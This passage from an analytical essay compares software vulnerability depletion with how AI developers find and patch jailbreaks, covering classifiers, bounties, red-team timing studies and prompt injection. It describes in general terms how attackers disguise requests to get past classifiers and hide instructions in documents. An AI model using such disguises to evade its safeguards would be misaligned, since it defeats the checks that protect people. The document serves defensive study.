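His results don't rule out substantial depletion. The line he fitted to FreeBSD's quarterly counts falls by 0.3 reports each quarter, a steep decline for a release with only 39 flaws in about three years. The decline wasn't statistically significant because the counts were so small and irregular.

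Rescorla drew a practical conclusion from the lack of clear depletion. Publishing a flaw leads to attacks on people who haven't installed the patch. Call the cost of those attacks C_pub, and the cost of secret attacks before publication C_priv. If p is the chance that attackers would otherwise find the flaw, publishing it reduces the expected cost only if

p(C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

If attacks after publication cost $100,000 and p is 20%, publishing is worthwhile only when the secret attacks would cost more than $400,000. If the stock of flaws is so large that p is close to zero, publishing is almost never worthwhile. Rescorla therefore suggested putting somewhat less effort into finding flaws and more into recovering from them, except for research into new classes of flaw.

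Whelan (2004), replying on the mailing list Bugtraq, compared this to a man in a sinking ship who bails out water, sees that the level hasn't fallen and stops bailing to trim the sails. In the model, once people stop fixing flaws, the stock grows by *a* every year, even if fixing had never made it shrink. That is a good argument for continuing to fix a program that developers keep changing. It doesn't fully answer Rescorla, because he studied old releases, which gain few new flaws.

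The dispute over p also depends on how often flaws are rediscovered. Ozment (2005) used data on repeated discoveries to challenge the claim that vulnerability hunters are unlikely to find the same flaw. He also fitted several statistical models to vulnerabilities in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD 2.2. Two models fitted acceptably and indicated that the supply was being depleted, but he warned that others might fit as well without indicating depletion.

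### The decline in OpenBSD

A year later, Ozment and Schechter collected better data for *Milk or Wine*. They combined OpenBSD's security page with four public databases to get a list of 140 vulnerabilities reported between May 1998 and November 2005. They then searched old versions of the source code by hand to find when each flaw first appeared. Of the 140, 87 were already in version 2.3, the earliest version they studied.

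Reports of flaws in this original code fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, a drop that is unlikely to be due to chance. Ozment and Schechter also tried seven models that engineers use to predict failures. Only one fitted the data and predicted new reports acceptably, and it estimated that 67.6% of the original flaws had been found by the end of the period. That implies about 129 flaws at the start and 42 still undiscovered. The supply shrank slowly, since it took at least 2.6 years to find half of the original flaws.

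The same data show how new flaws replace old ones. Their table of repairs by release, divided into two periods of roughly equal length, gives these totals:

| Where the flaw was | First seven releases | Last eight releases |
|---|---|---|
| Code from version 2.3 or earlier | 55 | 32 |
| Code added or changed later | 18 | 35 |
| All code | 73 | 67 |

Fixes to the original code fell by about half per release, but the total fell by only about a fifth. A count of all vulnerabilities would have shown little depletion, even though the supply in the original code was shrinking.

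The evidence has weaknesses. Ozment and Schechter counted closely related flaws found within a few days as one, and acknowledge that some of this grouping may exaggerate depletion. They also couldn't measure how much effort people put into looking for flaws. People may have lost interest in old code, although OpenBSD's reputation for security makes it an attractive target.

In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the study to 2020 and added nine years of Firefox. They traced the lines that each patch changed back to the release that introduced them. From 263 vulnerabilities in OpenBSD and 1,630 in Firefox, they concluded that the number remaining was falling in both, but found that today's developers do not necessarily write more secure code than earlier ones. In the model's terms, finders were reducing *N* with little contribution from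 *a*.

Firefox's later history shows how much such a conclusion depends on the tools available at the time. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026 alone, about a quarter as many as Shi and colleagues had counted over nine years. The two numbers aren't strictly comparable, because one entry in the older count can cover several bugs. But the drop in remaining vulnerabilities before 2020 didn't mean that Firefox was nearly free of them.

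One OpenBSD flaw survived longer than the 22 years that Shi and colleagues studied. In November 1998, Niels Provos added code for handling network connections. The code compared two numbers incorrectly, and certain values could crash the system. Provos recounts in *The day after the zero-days* (2026) that the mistake remained for 27 years in some of the most heavily reviewed code in the world, until Anthropic's Mythos model found it. He later reproduced the discovery with three other models, one of them open-weight.

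Vulnerabilities commonly survive for a long time outside OpenBSD too. A large study of open-source projects by Alexopoulos and colleagues (2022), cited by Lbath and colleagues, found that vulnerabilities can remain in the code for years before anyone fixes them. Lifetime measurements have their own bias, though, because they cover only flaws that someone has found and leave out the ones that have lasted longest.

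### Why counts mix density with effort

Vulnerability density is the number of vulnerabilities per unit of code, but researchers can count only the known ones. Suppose one program has 50 vulnerabilities per million lines and finders discover 10% of them, while another has 10 per million and finders discover half. Both have a known density of 5 per million, although the first started with five times as many vulnerabilities and has nine times as many left to find.

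Code that OpenBSD's developers added or changed in version 2.4 had 33 known vulnerabilities per million lines, compared with 8.6 in the original code. The developers may have been careless that year, or, as Ozment and Schechter suggest, people may have searched the new code more closely. Version 2.4 introduced OpenSSL and a program for exchanging encryption keys, and vulnerability hunters pay special attention to code that protects secrets.

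Shi and colleagues found that Firefox's vulnerability density was almost ten times OpenBSD's. Firefox's vulnerabilities also had shorter lifetimes in their study, perhaps because it has more developers and several test versions. In the simple model, a flaw stays in the code for an average of 1/h years, so shorter lifetimes suggest that people were finding a larger share of Firefox's flaws each year. That would explain some of the difference in known density.

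Interest in a program also changes as it ages. In the releases Rescorla studied, reports seemed to rise at first, perhaps because more people were installing the software. Few reports soon after release can therefore mean that few people have looked yet. Later, reports may fall because people looking for flaws have moved on to newer software. Rescorla couldn't correct for either effect because his only measure of effort was the number of flaws found, which was also what he was trying to explain.

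Counting the people who fix flaws doesn't fully solve this. *Software Security Economics* (Neuhaus and Plattner, 2012) examined 292 vulnerability reports for Mozilla, 66 for the Apache web server and 21 for Apache Tomcat. In Mozilla and Tomcat, the number of people committing fixes rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes. More people may have led to more fixes, but a project that receives more reports will also ask more people to help.

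### Old bugs in the 2026 surge

Lbath and colleagues put the monthly rate of reports of Critical or High severity flaws at least ten years old at 6 to 11 times the 2025 rate for July to October 2026. If finders were using up the supply, old bugs should be getting scarce instead.

The share of old bugs among reports helps show whether a new tool is finding a different mix of bugs or just more of them. Suppose 30% of the stock of bugs is at least ten years old. A tool that finds every kind of flaw four times as fast will produce four times as many reports of old bugs, but their share will stay at 30%. The share rises only if the tool is especially good at finding what earlier tools missed, or if people use it mainly on old code.

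Most of the increase in old, severe bugs followed the general rise in reports, but the share of old bugs among the dated records also rose by 6 to 9 percentage points. So finders were discovering all kinds of flaws faster, including some that earlier searches had missed. This is good evidence that the stock of old flaws was larger than reports before 2026 suggested. The sample is narrow, though, because Lbath and colleagues could date most of the kernel's records but only 2 to 3% of the others.

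They saw no sign of exhaustion by October 2026. That is weak evidence that plenty of flaws remain, because reports can keep rising until shortly before a stock runs out. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws, nobody adds more, and the share that finders discover doubles every year:

| Year | Share found | Flaws found | Flaws left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 50 | 950 |
| 2 | 10% | 95 | 855 |
| 3 | 20% | 171 | 684 |
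| 4 | 40% | 274 | 410 |
| 5 | 80% | 328 | 82 |

Reports rise every year even though 92% of the flaws disappear. The real search also intensified in 2026, with many more finders and better models, so we can't infer from the growing number of reports whether many flaws remain.

### How the surge might end

Heather Adkins, a Google security executive, posted a conceptual graph of the surge on X in August 2026. According to Lbath and colleagues, Adkins and some participants in that year's Linux kernel maintainers' summit expect the surge to end once people have checked the existing code with the new tools. This forecast assumes that vulnerabilities are sparse rather than plentiful, a distinction the security writer Bruce Schneier drew in 2014. Fixing 1,000 flaws removes a third of them if the code has 3,000, but makes almost no difference to an attacker if it has 300,000.

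Lbath and colleagues drew a scenario to illustrate how the surge in reports might end. Records that credit an AI system had been growing 8.8-fold a year (95% interval 5.3 to 14.8). In the scenario, this growth slows, reports peak when three practitioners expect the surge to end, and they then halve every 10 to 24 months.

If developers added no new flaws and h stayed constant, such a decline would require finders to remove 29 to 56% of the remaining stock each year. OpenBSD's original code improved much more slowly. In the model Ozment and Schechter fitted, the rate of new reports took about seven years to halve. Language models might well work faster than the volunteers who audited OpenBSD, but the scenario requires them to be much faster.

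Gaynor argues that teams can't end the surge by fixing one bug at a time. Some teams try to patch everything until reports return to their old level, which leaves no time for other improvements. He thinks a vulnerability is most useful as proof of a gap in a project's tools, which the team can then close, as in his database query example. Lbath and colleagues say that curl's Daniel Stenberg also doubts that fixing individual bugs will be enough.

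In the stock-and-flow model, fixing bugs individually makes their number level off at a/h rather than at zero. Adkins could therefore be right that reports will fall, and Gaynor could be right that the code will still contain many flaws when they do.

Suppose 60 of the 100 flaws that developers add each year belong to classes that a better tool or programming interface can prevent. Preventing them cuts a to 40, so with h still at 20% the stock settles at 200. Doubling the search effort without prevention leaves 250, and the team has to sustain the extra effort forever. Prevention also reduces long-run fixes from 100 a year to 40, which matters to a project whose maintainers can't keep up.

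Gaynor acknowledges that prevention can't remove every kind of flaw. Language models might also reduce *a*, without any change in programming methods, if developers use them to check new code before release. The end of the surge would then bring a lasting improvement. But if models also help developers write much more code, *a* could stay the same or rise.

Provos agrees that nobody can win by patching faster, but prefers to limit what an attacker can do with any flaw. One of his proposals is to block unapproved connections from a company's servers to outside addresses, so an attacker who breaks in can't easily download more tools. In his own analysis of published breaches, three such controls would have hindered about 65% of the incidents. These controls don't reduce the number of flaws, so they would be useful whichever side is right about how the surge ends.

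### Data that could decide the question

The most direct test would hold the search effort constant by running the same model with the same budget on the same programs every six months, after developers have fixed the earlier findings. If the number of new findings drops sharply, the programs are running out of flaws that this model can find. Testers should run any newer model separately to keep the comparison valid. If the newer model finds many severe flaws in code where the old one had stopped finding any, the earlier fixes removed only the flaws that were easy for the old model to find.

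Two independent searches of the same code would also help estimate how many flaws it contains. If one team finds 100 flaws and another finds 80, with 40 in common, a standard estimate of the total is 100 × 80/40, or 200. With four in common, the estimate is 2,000. The teams would need different methods, because two teams using the same model will tend to find the same flaws and so underestimate how many remain.

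Researchers could check whether developers are adding fewer flaws by counting those discovered within a fixed time after each release, as Ozment and Schechter did using a four-year window. Researchers would again have to account for search effort, since a model may take a week to find flaws that once took years to find.

Public records lack most of this information. They seldom name the tool that found a flaw, and they omit searches that found nothing. Lbath and colleagues recommend that records name the tool, and that finders who use language models publish how many programs they searched and how many reports they sent. Even a list of programs searched without result would help distinguish code with few flaws left from code nobody has examined.

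## How model developers find and patch jailbreaks

Developers patch jailbreaks by retraining the language model or the filters around it. They have no faulty line of code to correct, because the model learned its behaviour from examples. They worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work on most forbidden requests in a field such as biological weapons. A jailbreak that works only occasionally is of little use to someone without expert knowledge, who would need help with many steps and couldn't tell a wrong answer from a right one.

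### The safeguards

Developers usually combine three kinds of safeguard. Refusal training uses examples to teach the model to decline harmful requests. Classifiers are separate models, usually smaller, that score the user's request, the model's answer or both, and block whatever scores too high. Account monitoring looks for suspicious patterns across past conversations, so that the developer can restrict or ban a user.

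OpenAI's GPT-5.6 has several classifiers, according to the security firm NeuralTrust. One kind reads the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while writing) and pauses the answer if they suggest harmful content is coming. A fast classifier picks out conversations about hacking or biology, and a second model then decides whether the answer breaks OpenAI's rules. For GPT-5.6's successor, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added a stricter refusal policy for accounts it considers high risk, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

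Layers of defense help most when they fail on different requests. If refusal training misses 10% of attacks and a classifier misses 5%, only 0.5% get past both, provided the failures are independent. But a jailbreak that disguises the request may get past both.

### From a report to a patch

Developers differ in the details, but a patch goes through roughly these steps:

1. Someone finds a jailbreak. It may be a red-teamer (a person the developer asks to attack the model), a bounty hunter, an automated attacker or the developer's own monitoring staff.
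2. The developer reproduces it and checks whether it works on other requests too.
3. A language model writes many variants of it, which become training examples. Developers add harmless requests so that the classifier learns the difference.
4. The developer retrains the classifier or the model.
5. The developer tests the new version on ordinary conversations to count false refusals, and on old jailbreaks to check that earlier fixes still work.
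6. The developer deploys it.

Automated attackers now do much of the searching for jailbreaks. In the GPT-5.6 system card, which describes the model's safety tests, OpenAI reports using over 700,000 GPU hours looking for universal jailbreaks, equivalent to running one GPU for about 80 years. In tests of a related attack, which hides instructions in material an agent reads, OpenAI says its automated attacker GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers.

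### Blocking a whole family after one example

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) made an early case for this routine in *Rapid Response*. Attackers had broken some of the best published defences within hours of release, so the researchers proposed that developers watch for new jailbreaks and quickly block all similar ones, instead of trying to resist every attack in advance.

Peng and colleagues compared five ways of using known jailbreaks to defend a model against similar ones, from simple text-matching rules to retraining a classifier that reads the user's request. They tested these defences on six known families of jailbreak. Each defence saw one or more successful examples from each family, and a language model wrote up to 1,000 variants per family. The researchers then attacked with new examples from the same families, and with altered versions that the defence had not seen.

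Retraining the classifier worked best. After one example per family, it cut the success rate of familiar attacks by 99.6% and of altered ones by 93.6%, averaged over three language models. Without the variants, about 12% of all attacks still succeeded, compared with 1.3% when the classifier was trained on the full set. Text-matching rules also did well against familiar attacks but lost more of their effectiveness on altered ones than the classifier did, much as a software fix can block the reported input without fixing the underlying flaw.

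The altered attacks were chosen in advance, but an attacker who encounters the patch can keep trying until something works. The method also requires the developer to notice a successful jailbreak soon after it happens. Peng and colleagues add that it is suited to preventing harms that take many exchanges with the model, and may be inadequate where a single answer could do great damage.

Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, work out when repeated patching would eventually cover everything. Suppose there are N possible attacks, testers have at least a chance ε of finding each unpatched one in every round, every patch works, and no update undoes an earlier one. The chance that any attack remains is then at most δ after

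t = ln(N/δ) / ε rounds

With a million jailbreaks, a 1% chance of finding each one per week and δ = 5%, that takes about 1,700 weeks, or 32 years. Generating variants can shorten the wait by letting each patch block a whole family of jailbreaks. If each family has ten members, finding any one of them is enough, so the weekly chance of finding each family is about 10% and the wait falls to about 150 weeks.

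The guarantee no longer holds if the number of possible attacks keeps growing, as it does when models accept longer conversations or get new tools. Developers still patch each jailbreak eventually, but there may always be unpatched ones. The assumption that updates never undo earlier ones is also doubtful, since further training can weaken a model's refusals. OpenAI tests Astra against jailbreaks from earlier rounds for this reason.

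### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's version of the routine starts from a constitution, a plain-language list of what a classifier should allow, such as explanations of school chemistry, and what it should block, such as help obtaining restricted chemicals. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) had a model without refusal training write requests and answers of both kinds. They then expanded this set by translating and paraphrasing the examples and adding known jailbreak techniques. With this data they trained one classifier to read requests and another to score the answer as the model writes it, so the system can stop an answer midway. To cover a new danger, Anthropic can edit the list and generate new data.

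Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The participants had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In an estimated 3,000 or more hours of attempts, nobody got all ten answered in even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. One reported attack seemed to succeed, but only because an ordinary software bug let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer.

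The prototype refused too many harmless requests to be suitable for general use. A later version blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts in an automated test, while the model alone blocked 14%. The later version increased the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and used 23.7% more computation. In February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a version of the system, and one participant found a universal jailbreak.

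Further tests turned up more jailbreaks. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports four for this generation of classifiers, and they took an average of 27 hours each to find. Attackers disguised requests and answers so that neither looked harmful when read alone. Such disguises also confuse the model. One cut Claude Opus 4's score on a set of hard science questions from 74% to 49%, and another cut it to 32%. The difference between the two suggests that attackers can find disguises that impair the model less.

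Anthropic responded with a classifier that reads the answer together with the request. This was harder to fool but used 50% more computation, so the team put a less computationally demanding classifier in front of it to pick out suspicious conversations. In the final version, this first check is a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the model's own activations. The model computes these activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier.

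A serious jailbreak in the table is one that got more than five of eight questions answered in at least half the detail of an unprotected model:

| System | Serious jailbreaks | Attempts | Per million attempts | Relative computation | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 150% | 0.038% |
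| The same in two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The saving in computation is large and clear. The gain in security is less certain, because there were so few jailbreaks and because the questions and rewards changed between tests. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 serious jailbreaks on average, but there would still be a 12% chance of seeing one or none. The final system also refuses slightly more traffic than the two before it.

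Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours. This is encouraging but not conclusive. Nobody in the bounty programme found one for the two-stage system either, but experts outside it later did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

### How long an expert needs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before and after release, measures how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. They have found one in every system tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. In tests of biological misuse, the search took 10 minutes for one leading system and over 7 hours for another released six months later.

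The fortyfold increase is real progress for the better-protected system, but it doesn't describe models in general. The 10-minute attack used a jailbreak that was already public, while the other attack required a new one. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that AISI needed about 5 hours to get past safeguards for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful requests. AISI also found almost no relation between how capable a model is and how well it resists attack. Resistance depends on how much work the developer puts into safeguards. That work does little for open-weight models, because users can switch off the classifiers and easily remove the refusal training, and the developer can't patch copies already downloaded.

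More recent tests concern hacking. The Decoder reports that AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious request OpenAI supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking the final version. For GPT-5.6, AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours, according to a summary of the system card by the security firm Penligent. OpenAI fixed the ones AISI reported, and AISI expected further testing to uncover similar jailbreaks. OpenAI's launch announcements for Astra give no comparable figure for the time needed to develop a jailbreak.

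These times seem to conflict with Anthropic's 1,736 hours without a universal jailbreak, partly because the two are counted differently. Anthropic adds up everyone's hours, including those of people who never came close, while AISI gives the time of experts who succeeded. The models and subjects differ too. AISI's experts may also know more than an outside attacker. When they tested GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI gave them versions without refusal training and let them view its safety monitors, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. An attacker without such access would probably need longer, but automation could reduce the time. In February 2026 UK AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

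### Bounties and the speed of repair

Anthropic's $15,000 offer was for invited participants, and payment depended on how many of the questions they got answered. OpenAI launched a $500,000 red-teaming challenge with its open-weight models in August 2025, Dataconomy (2025) reports. Its findings could improve later models but not the copies already downloaded. In April 2026 OpenAI announced a public bounty for a universal jailbreak alongside GPT-5.5, according to F41LUR3-F1R57's *AI Safety Research Digest* (2026). These programmes mostly reward a method that works across a whole subject, whereas software bounties pay for single flaws, so someone who finds a trick that works on two questions out of ten may have little reason to report it.

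OpenAI's 2026 documents describe how it repairs jailbreaks but don't give a typical repair time. The GPT-5.6 system card says OpenAI reproduces each reported jailbreak, fixes it and tests again. For Astra, OpenAI has a round-the-clock rapid-response programme, and it is working with other companies on a common scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks. The closest to a measured repair time is an earlier case, summarised by Burges Salmon, in which OpenAI fixed two flaws in ChatGPT Agent within one business day. Those attacks combined ordinary software flaws with hijacking the agent, so the repair time is little guide to how quickly a company can retrain a classifier.

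In OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra itself refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but an attacker can try more than once. If ten different jailbreaks each had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past the model's refusals, at least one would succeed 59% of the time. The classifiers and account monitoring would then have to stop the attack.

### What patching costs

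Classifiers once required a lot of extra computation, but Anthropic's probe has eliminated most of it. False refusals are harder to avoid because real attacks are so rare. Suppose a service handles 10 million requests a day, 100 of them from people who want help with a weapon. A classifier that blocks 0.05% of traffic blocks 5,000 requests. Even if it catches all 100 dangerous ones, 98% of the requests it blocks are harmless.

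The average false refusal rate also doesn't show which users are affected. If biology requests made up 1% of traffic and received all the false refusals, about one in 20 of them would be wrongly blocked. The actual distribution is unknown, but Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the comparison classifiers did.

Safeguards can also block legitimate security work, because a defender confirming a flaw makes much the same request as an attacker. Maintainers increasingly want a working demonstration with each report, which a safeguard against exploits can block. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wants, and warned that they might interrupt long tasks and work with no obvious link to security. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) claims that Astra refuses fewer harmless requests than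 GPT-5.6 Sol. That claim is about the model's own refusals, so it can be true alongside the warning, which is about the checks around the model.

Developers try to recover some of the legitimate work lost to refusals by giving trusted users more freedom. OpenAI's Daybreak programme has one level of access for most defenders and another for authorised vulnerability research. The second includes GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse fewer requests that could serve either attack or defence. A security firm can probably prove its eligibility more easily than a volunteer who maintains a library alone. Approved users also become targets, because an attacker who steals one of their accounts no longer needs a jailbreak for many requests.

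## Software patching and jailbreak patching compared

Someone finds a jailbreak, the developer repairs it, and people start looking for the next one. Software vulnerabilities go through the same routine, but most of its stages work differently:

| | Software vulnerability | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as one flaw | A mistake in the code, usually with its own CVE record | No agreed unit |
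| Locating the cause | Usually possible, often down to a few lines | Rarely possible |
| Checking a fix | The old exploit fails and the program still works | How many attacks it blocks and how many harmless requests it refuses |
| Comparing versions | Often reveals the flaw | Hosted model: attackers see only different answers |
| Reaching users | Can take over six months to reach 90% of company machines | Hosted model: at once. Released weights: never, for anyone who keeps the old copy |
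| Variants | About 7% of fixes are incomplete | Some rewordings usually still work |
| Removing a whole class | Memory-safe languages, safe database queries | No established method |
| What the attacker's cost measures | The price of an exploit that may work on unpatched machines for years | The time to find a jailbreak that works until the developer notices |

### What counts as one flaw

Anthropic pays a bounty for universal jailbreaks. Most jailbreaks are narrower, and Anthropic says there is no agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak is.

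This caused a dispute in June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with safeguards meant to stop people from using it to find and exploit software flaws. According to Anthropic, testers had attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak. Amazon then found a way to make the model look for security holes. The US government restricted exports of the model, and it was unavailable for three weeks.

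Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* reports that less capable models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, found the same holes when given the same request. Anthropic therefore considered the jailbreak minor. Techzine agreed, though it admitted it knew few of the details.

Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a severity scale for jailbreaks. Quartz (2026) lists the scale's four measures: how much capability a jailbreak adds, how wide a range of tasks it affects, how easily someone could use it to do harm, and how easily others could discover it.

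The first measure has no close equivalent in software. A flaw in PHP is no less serious because another program has a similar one, but a jailbreak adds little if a freely available model will do the same work without one. So a jailbreak can become less severe without being fixed if someone releases a better open-weight model.

### Fixes with an unknown edge

In the picture program from the patch-diffing example, the fix rejects any title longer than 16 bytes. The developer knows why the old version failed, and anyone can check that the new one accepts a 16-byte title and rejects a 17-byte one.

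Microsoft's AI red team says in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) that jailbreaks are harder to characterize than software vulnerabilities. When a prompt produces a harmful answer, testers may not know how often it will do so again, why it worked, or which other prompts would work too. Developers therefore report a success rate. For example, Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that Fable 5's new classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases.

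How useful the remaining 1% is to an attacker depends on why those attempts succeed. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the attacker can keep trying until one works or the developer bans the account. If success depends on the wording, an attacker who finds the right wording can reuse it until the developer notices.

Majumdar and Chavan point out that one successful retest is not enough to confirm a fix in a system whose answers vary. To be 95% confident that a jailbreak works in fewer than one attempt in 100, a tester needs about 300 failed attempts in a row. Even then, the result covers only the kind of attempt tested.

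Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBench*, examined what a repair does to requests close to the one that prompted it. They collected 400 cases in which one of eight open-weight models had given a useful answer to a harmful request. For each case, another model wrote 19 harmful variants, such as paraphrases, translations and misspellings, and ten harmless requests with similar wording or structure. The researchers then tried four kinds of activation steering, which pushes a model's internal activations towards refusal while it runs. These are the averages for four small models, with 50 cases each:

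| Repair | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 98% |
| AlphaSteer | 80% | 90% |
| AdaSteer | 85% | 83% |
| CAST | 73% | 80% |
| AST | 90% | 52% |

AST applies the same push to every request. It blocked more harmful requests than the other three methods, but it also refused almost half of the harmless ones. The other methods adjust the push to each request and did less damage, but each let through at least 15% of the harmful requests. The flaws were also inconsistent. Before any repair, the models refused 30% of the harmful requests, although they had answered the original in every case.

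Ordinary tests can miss this damage. CAST reduced one Llama model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by only 0.07 percentage points, but the share of similar harmless requests that the model answered fell by 26 points.

These models are much smaller than the leading ones, and companies such as Anthropic rely heavily on classifiers, so the percentages may not apply to fixes for commercial systems. But developers could run the same test on a classifier, and outsiders would learn more from the result than from the share of known attacks that a fix blocks.

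### Updates that reach everyone at once

A developer that hosts its own model can update it for every user at once, so a hosted model has almost no patch gap. Attackers have no old and new code to compare. They can resend an old jailbreak and see that it now fails, but no users are left on the old version for them to attack. Users can still exploit a jailbreak while the developer is working on the fix. The developer can also take the whole model offline, whereas each PHP operator had to decide separately whether to shut down its website.

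A jailbreak repaired on one model may still work on another company's model. In *PatchBench*, 68 of the 309 different harmful requests appear among the selected failures of at least two models. The true overlap is probably larger, because Canesse and colleagues kept only 50 failures per model. The study did not test whether jailbreaks transfer, but if they do, publishing the details of a repaired jailbreak could help people attack other models, much as a published software fix helps them attack unpatched machines.

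The patch gap can last forever for released weights, because someone who keeps an old copy of an open-weight model may be the attacker and have good reason not to update it. The owner of an unpatched server, by contrast, would usually be the victim of an attack and so has a reason to install the fix. Faster updates help a lot with browsers, but they can't solve this problem for released weights.

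### Whether a whole class can disappear

Google reduced memory errors in Android by writing new code in memory-safe languages, and Gaynor's team ended SQL injection in an old web application by changing how it built database queries. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that prompt injection, a related attack on language models, may never have such a solution.

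In prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions into material that a model will read. A job applicant might hide a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve the application. A safe database query keeps the command separate from the visitor's text, but a language model receives the employer's instructions and the CV as one sequence of text and predicts what comes next. Training can make it favour the employer's instructions, but nothing guarantees that it will. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) says that the lack of a strict boundary also gives models their flexibility.

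David C's argument suggests that jailbreaks are even harder to eliminate, though he does not discuss them. In a jailbreak, the harmful request comes from the user, whose instructions the model is supposed to follow, so even a perfect barrier between instructions and documents would let it through. The developer has to judge which requests are harmful, and an attacker and a defender may ask for the same thing.

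For prompt injection, David C recommends limiting the damage with ordinary code. For example, a model that reads an email from a stranger should have no more permissions than the stranger. This is similar to sandboxing. It can stop a hijacked model from deleting files or sending money, but it doesn't help when the model's answer is itself the harm.

Removing dangerous material from the training data comes closer to eliminating a class of jailbreaks, because a model can't repeat instructions it never learned. But it might still work some of them out from other knowledge. This approach works poorly against hacking, since a model that can repair software flaws needs much of the knowledge required to exploit them.

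### Whether high costs are enough

Microsoft's red team argues that developers need to make jailbreaks cost more than they are worth to attackers, as in the rest of computer security, but don't need to eliminate them. The team recommends repeated rounds of attack and repair, which Microsoft used on its Phi-3 models. It expects developers to largely contain prompt injection without eliminating it, as they have done with the buffer overflows of the early 2000s.

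In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) also want AI testers to borrow more from software security. They criticize testers for focusing narrowly on flaws in the model and neglecting decades of security practice.

Hardened phones are the best precedent for this view. They still contain flaws, but brokers offer millions of dollars for a working exploit chain. Developers of hosted models also have advantages over phone makers, because they can update everyone at once and watch for suspicious use.

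Jailbreaks have so far been much cheaper than software exploits. At $200 an hour for an expert's time, the UK AI Security Institute's two biological-misuse jailbreaks cost about $33 and $1,400. At the same rate, the 1,736 hours that people spent on Anthropic's latest classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak would have cost about $350,000. These figures are only a rough guide because they come from different systems and different ways of counting hours. They suggest that strong safeguards could make jailbreaks as expensive as some software exploits, but not every major system has them.

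Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, claims to prove that some harmful prompts will get past any fixed set of safeguards. His proof seems to show less than that. The statement it shows to be unprovable is about the length of the shortest program that could produce a prompt, not about whether a filter would block the prompt. A filter that blocked every prompt would stop every jailbreak, though it would make the model unusable. Vassilev also thinks updates help, because prompts that worked against the old safeguards may fail against the new ones.

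The practical objection is stronger. Matt Fredrikson, who runs the security company Gray Swan AI, told The Spokesman-Review that determined people can get past safeguards, sometimes without much effort. The newspaper's article, *Why AI safety controls are not very effective*, adds that some people who find jailbreaks keep them private, so developers may not know what to fix.

*Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* draws a parallel with image-recognition systems, where early defences each blocked one kind of manipulated image and attackers moved on to another. Methods that could prove a system safe against a defined range of changes to an image eventually worked better. On this view, jailbreak repairs resemble Microsoft's first patch for the Windows printing flaw, which stopped the known exploit but left another way to trigger the same bug.

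Mitigations made buffer overflows harder to exploit, but memory errors remained common in Android until Google moved new code to memory-safe languages. By comparison, developers who patch jailbreaks can hope to make them harder to carry out but have little reason to expect them to run out. Many software mitigations also enforce an exact rule, such as never running code from memory that holds data, while a classifier has no rule that precise.

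### A game between developer and attacker

Majumdar and Chavan use a Stackelberg game to work out when finding and repairing flaws is enough to deter an attacker. In such a game, one side moves first and the other sees that move before responding:

1. The developer decides how much to spend on automated testing, human red-teaming and incident response. This determines the rate m at which it finds a flaw before an attack, and the rate μ at which it repairs one after an attack begins.
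2. The attacker sees these rates and chooses an amount of effort a, at a cost of c per unit.
3. Both sides search for the same flaw. The attacker finds it at rate ra, where r is the rate per unit of effort.
4. If the developer finds it first, the attacker gets nothing. Otherwise, the attacker gains v for each day until the repair.

The average time to repair is 1/μ days, so the attacker's expected profit is

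(v/μ) × ra/(ra + m) − ca

The fraction is the chance that the attacker finds the flaw first. When the attacker makes very little effort, this chance is about ra/m, so each unit of effort brings in about vr/(mμ). Further units bring in less. If even the first unit earns no more than it costs, the attacker does best to stay away. The developer therefore deters the attack if

mμ ≥ vr/c

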